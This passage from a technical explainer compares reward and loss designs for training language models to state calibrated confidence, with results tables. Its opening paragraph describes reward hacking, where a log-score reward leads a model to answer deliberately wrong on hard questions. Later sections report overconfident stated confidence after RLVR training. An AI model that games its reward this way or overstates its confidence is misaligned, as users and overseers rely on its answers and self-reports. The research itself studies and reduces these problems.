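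The log score is harder to fix because it has no lower bound. When the chance p of a correct answer is small, a model that states p honestly still loses about p(1 − ln p) on average, while the bonus for correctness adds only p. Since −ln p grows without limit as p falls, some questions will always be hard enough for the loss to exceed the bonus. Reducing the weight of the log score only lowers the value of p at which this happens. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of hacking at about a fifth of the weight, where a deliberately wrong answer scores better only if the chance of being correct is below roughly 1.3%. The log score did not cause this problem in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment because the model gave only a probability, with no separate answer that it could deliberately get wrong.

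The theory is better at predicting which rewards a model could exploit than when a model will exploit them. On the original HotpotQA, with all the texts included, the two exploitable combinations lowered accuracy by at most a point. On DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics problems, both reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1−t) and abstaining earns nothing. Imagine setting the same question in many exams, one for each threshold t, with weights w(t). A model that states confidence c answers in every exam with a threshold below c and abstains in the rest. Its total for a right answer, f, and for a wrong one, g, are

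$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With w(t) = 2(1−t), the totals for a correct and an incorrect answer at stated confidence c are 1 − (1−c)² and −c², which is the RLCR reward. Under any positive weighting with finite totals, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being correct, and it earns more by improving that chance.

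### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The MIT team trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA, with some relevant paragraphs missing, and on mathematics. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second model trained only to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points, and the results on unfamiliar data are averages over six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

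| Training data and method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| RLVR with second model | 72.9% | 10 | 52.5% | 33 |
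| RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was roughly half that of RLVR, but still large at 21 to 25 points. *Beyond Binary Rewards* acknowledges this, and reports that the trained model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

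RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Tests on HotpotQA separated the two effects. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 37 points to 34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 3 points to 9 and made its responses less than half as long. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

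### Rewards that lean towards caution or confidence

Squared error penalizes a stated confidence that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low. Other proper rewards can penalize overstatement and understatement differently, though stating the true chance still earns the best average reward under all of them. Tan and colleagues ordered a series of these rewards from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. The table shows the average loss for misstating a true chance of 60%, calculated from their formulas.

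| Reward | Loss for stating 80% | Loss for stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Squared error (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The differences between the rewards matter only because training stops short of the optimum in practice. Overconfidence in the trained models broadly followed the order of the rewards, and was highest when the reward scored correctness alone and lower towards the cautious end. This pattern held for Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, and for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B on the HotpotQA version. Qwen3-4B did not follow it on DeepMath-103K, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a high rate of badly formatted replies that counted as errors.

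In one case, caution came with lower accuracy. On the easier DeepMath questions, Qwen2.5-3B was right 53.1% of the time when trained on correctness alone, but only 33.1% of the time with the Brier-log hybrid. In theory, the hybrid reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but that guarantee applies at the optimum and evidently doesn't ensure that a model learns equally well during training.

### Scoring the number in supervised fine-tuning

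A developer can also score stated confidence without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question, check the answer, and read off the probability q_i that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to N, for example each whole percentage from 0 to 100. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

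The ConfTuner loss differs from ordinary SFT in treating the confidence tokens as numbers. Suppose the model is right on 60% of some questions that it can't tell apart. If a developer labelled right answers "100%" and wrong ones "0%" and used the cross-entropy loss, the loss would be lowest when the model wrote "100%" with probability 0.6 and "0%" with probability 0.4. Under the ConfTuner loss, that mixture has an average loss of 0.48, while always writing "60%" has an average loss of 0.24. The ConfTuner loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest its true chance of being right.

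Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence before and after training, in percentage points.

| Model | HotpotQA (trained on) | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | School mathematics | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 4.1 | 19.0 → 3.9 | 37.7 → 19.6 | 19.0 → 12.8 | 14.7 → 13.9 |
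| Ministral-8B | 67.7 → 10.3 | 37.2 → 17.4 | 57.5 → 27.2 | 29.3 → 21.3 | 28.1 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 → 42.1 | 43.0 → 35.5 | 47.9 → 34.8 | 13.1 → 13.0 | 22.0 → 18.2 |

The error fell in all fifteen cases, though by very different amounts. Qwen was still off by 42 points on the dataset it had trained on, so training with a proper score doesn't ensure that a model gets near the optimum.

### Numbers that the model rarely writes

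One obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples. Before training, the models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* stated less than 50% in fewer than one response in twenty. The paper proves that the push on each confidence value is proportional to the probability π_i that the model already gives it:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

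Here η_i is the logit of value i, u_i is its average reward, and J is the average reward over all values. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "50%" with probability 0.01, the gradient on the logit of "50%" is about 0.003. If it wrote each half the time, the gradient would be 0.073, about 25 times as large.

The ConfTuner loss has the same gradient because it computes exactly the average that reinforcement learning estimates by sampling. This removes the sampling noise, but the gradient still has little effect on confidence values that the model rarely states, which may help explain why Qwen2.5-7B changed so little.

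The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response. They then drew equal numbers of examples for every target value so that the training data covered the whole range evenly. The model learnt to state low confidence after its wrong answers, but the researchers excluded the reasoning in those answers from the loss so that the model would not learn to repeat the mistakes.

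For Qwen3-8B, starting from CalibSFT lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) after reinforcement learning with RLCR from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. Accuracy rose by about two points on both. Starting from CalibSFT also lowered ECE with each of the four other confidence rewards tested. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT made the model's stated confidence worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on other subjects, lowering AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

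### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts to reason or after it has answered, and the two numbers mean different things. Before reasoning, the number can only estimate how often the model solves such questions. Afterwards, it can take account of how the attempt went. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask for both. For each question the model samples a group of responses. The reward compares the first number with the group's success rate, p̂, and the second with the correctness z of that particular answer:

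$$R = z + \text{format} + \left[1 - (q_{\text{before}} - \hat p)^2\right] + \left[1 - (q_{\text{after}} - z)^2\right]$$

The format term is 1 when a reply has all the required parts. The initial number hardly improved at first, because it varied so little within a group that the other terms outweighed it. The researchers therefore trained that number alone for 100 to 400 of the 500 steps.

The researchers trained two Cohere models only on mathematics. All methods started from the same checkpoint, which already included a confidence figure in its replies. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, of the confidence stated after each answer. For mathematics, the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions as the reported results, so those figures somewhat understate the error.

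| Model and test | Start | RLVR | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 20.8 | 21.1 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 7B, GPQA (science) | 41.9 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 27.6 | 31.7 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 72.0 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 29.6 |
| 30B, mathematics | 13.7 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 30B, GPQA (science) | 24.8 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 29.8 | 41.8 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
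| 30B, SimpleQA | 88.7 | 94.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 |

CALIBER had a lower error than RLCR in every comparison, but both did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. These models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and even the better-calibrated ones stated far too much confidence.

To check that the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, which raised the error in all six tests outside mathematics by 3 to 23 points. In theory, only the change to the last number's target should do harm. Scoring the first number on single answers only makes its target noisier, because the average outcome of single answers is the success rate. Scoring the last number on the group's success rate, however, trains the model to ignore the information in the solution it has just written. Still, the model made modest use of that information. Outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence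 rose by an average of 5.0 points over the course of a right answer and fell by 3.6 over a wrong one.

### What becomes of an unscored number

The RLVR column is the most useful evidence here on why stated confidence rises. Those runs had no rater, no preference data and no reward for stating a high number, yet ECE rose in all eight tests. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the 7B model's mean stated confidence on GPQA was at most 78% before RLVR. Afterward, its accuracy was only three points higher, at 38.6%, and its ECE was 60.9 points, which leaves little room for anything but a stated confidence of almost 100% every time.

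A reward for correctness does not depend on the stated confidence, so something else must have changed it. One possible cause is the accidental link described earlier, in which high percentages accompany right answers and are reinforced when those answers are rewarded. The starting models met that condition: on mathematics their confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 and 0.61, so right answers tended to come with higher percentages. After RLVR the AUROC was close to 0.5. Random drift towards a percentage that was already common would look much the same, and Finlay and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

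The controlled runs establish that stated confidence drifts when no term in the objective constrains it, and that adding such a term largely stops the drift on questions like those in training. The success of scoring doesn't show what caused the inflation, because a strong enough penalty will lower inflated confidence whatever the cause. The same is true of label smoothing, bounded margins and the other remedies. Training also didn't always start from well-calibrated confidence. In the MIT experiments, the base model was already overconfident by about 50 points on HotpotQA.

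### The dispute over lost accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that scoring correctness and confidence together makes models less accurate. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics scored 32.8% on the AIME 2024 competition problems with RLCR and 40.0% with ordinary GRPO. On one set of programming tasks, RLCR scored 26.7% and GRPO 32.0%.

The AIME difference is about two problems out of 30, and the average difference over the five mathematics benchmarks is smaller. RLCR averaged 56.5% and GRPO 57.4% when both stated their confidence, and RLCR did better on three of the five. GRPO averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so asking for one seems to have lowered the score more than the RLCR reward did.

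The paper supports its claim with a proof that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration in an overconfident model. If more confident responses are more often right, training for accuracy makes them more common and so raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it. But the proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving what calibration requires. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 95% confidence in its right answers and 82.5% in its wrong ones, for an average of 90%. Shifting one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by only an eighth of a point, so the gap between them shrinks.

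The two terms more plausibly interfere because GRPO raises or lowers the probability of all the tokens in a response together. If seven correct responses have a stated confidence of 90% and an eighth has 30%, RLCR gives the seven a reward of 0.99 each and the eighth 0.51. Training then makes the whole eighth response less likely, including its sound reasoning. The paper's own method, DCPO, avoids this by rewarding the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 12.8 points. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 25.8 points.

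DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule for single outcomes. Its target mixes the group's success rate with the response's own correctness. If the two are weighted equally, a model that is right 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% confidence.

Other groups mostly found little or no loss of accuracy. In the CalibSFT experiments, which also used Qwen3-8B, the model scored 65.3% on mathematics with RLCR and 64.2% with RLVR. Outside mathematics, it scored 44.0% and 43.9%. DCPO had no accuracy advantage in those experiments. In Finlay and colleagues' runs, accuracy on mathematics fell by less than a point with RLCR and by one to two points with CALIBER.

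Their 30B model was an exception on GPQA, where RLCR scored 42.8% and RLVR 59.9%. The cause is unclear, because CALIBER contains the same confidence term and also applies its reward to every token, yet it scored 58.0%. In the MIT experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8% when a short round of SFT preceded RLCR, and the team suspects that the SFT made the model forget other skills. Scoring confidence therefore appears to reduce accuracy only slightly on average, but a developer would need to check for large drops on particular tasks.

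### How far trained self-assessment carries

A model could come to state confidence that matches its accuracy either by learning to detect its own uncertainty, which would help on any subject, or by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to find out which by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The test topics differed from the training topics.

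Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.04) with the probability they gave to the right option. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a probe trained together with the model, so it measures what the model can learn about itself rather than what it would write.

The researchers then compared the trained models' confidence with *output consistency*, which is how concentrated a model's probabilities were on one option, whether right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, tested on new medical topics, confidence correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also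 followed consistency more closely. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

Consistency is a good guide to correctness when a model's answers vary on the questions it gets wrong, but not when it picks the same wrong option every time. The trained confidence was far too high on those questions, which limits what such training can repair. *The Alignment Paradox* sampled tuned models repeatedly and found many errors of this kind. If fine-tuning makes wrong answers more consistent, a self-assessment that relies on consistency will be overconfident too.

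Yax and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning, so the result may not apply fully to reasoning models. A separate study of stated percentages supports the same conclusion. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on targets based on how much its own answers agreed. On new questions from the three training datasets, ECE fell from between 41 and 75 points to between 4 and 8. It fell only from 33 to 20 on unfamiliar legal questions and from 23 to 18 on medical ones. On TruthfulQA it rose from 10 to 18, but the change was not statistically significant. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, on which a model might be consistently wrong.

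Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on either this task or confidence rating brought no reliable improvement on the other, so a model can learn to report its confidence in one format without gaining a general ability to estimate its own accuracy. Training on both tasks lowered the error on the legal and medical questions to 15 points each.

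### Calibrated decisions as a product

On 15 September 2026, the company TypeSafe announced Jev, a model that chooses among options set by the user and gives each a probability, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that TypeSafe has not published the details of its training method, which it calls *reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions*. They add that where the right answers are known, a developer can train directly on a proper scoring rule and reach the same optimum with less noise. They also cite an independent comparison in which swapping the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers.

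In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) objects that no such model can be guaranteed to give every customer calibrated probabilities, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose half the emails in the training data are spam, and the model correctly gives a certain kind of message a 70% chance of being spam. For a customer whose mail is only 10% spam but otherwise similar, the true chance for the same message is about 21%. The model still gives 70%, because the text is the same.

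The objection also applies to RLCR and the other methods here, whose stated confidence was most accurate on questions like those in training. But it doesn't excuse every error. Molas also cites a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads, even though the prompt contained the right probability. He recommends using Jev's probabilities for ranking, and fitting a correction on a few hundred of one's own labelled examples before relying on the numbers themselves.
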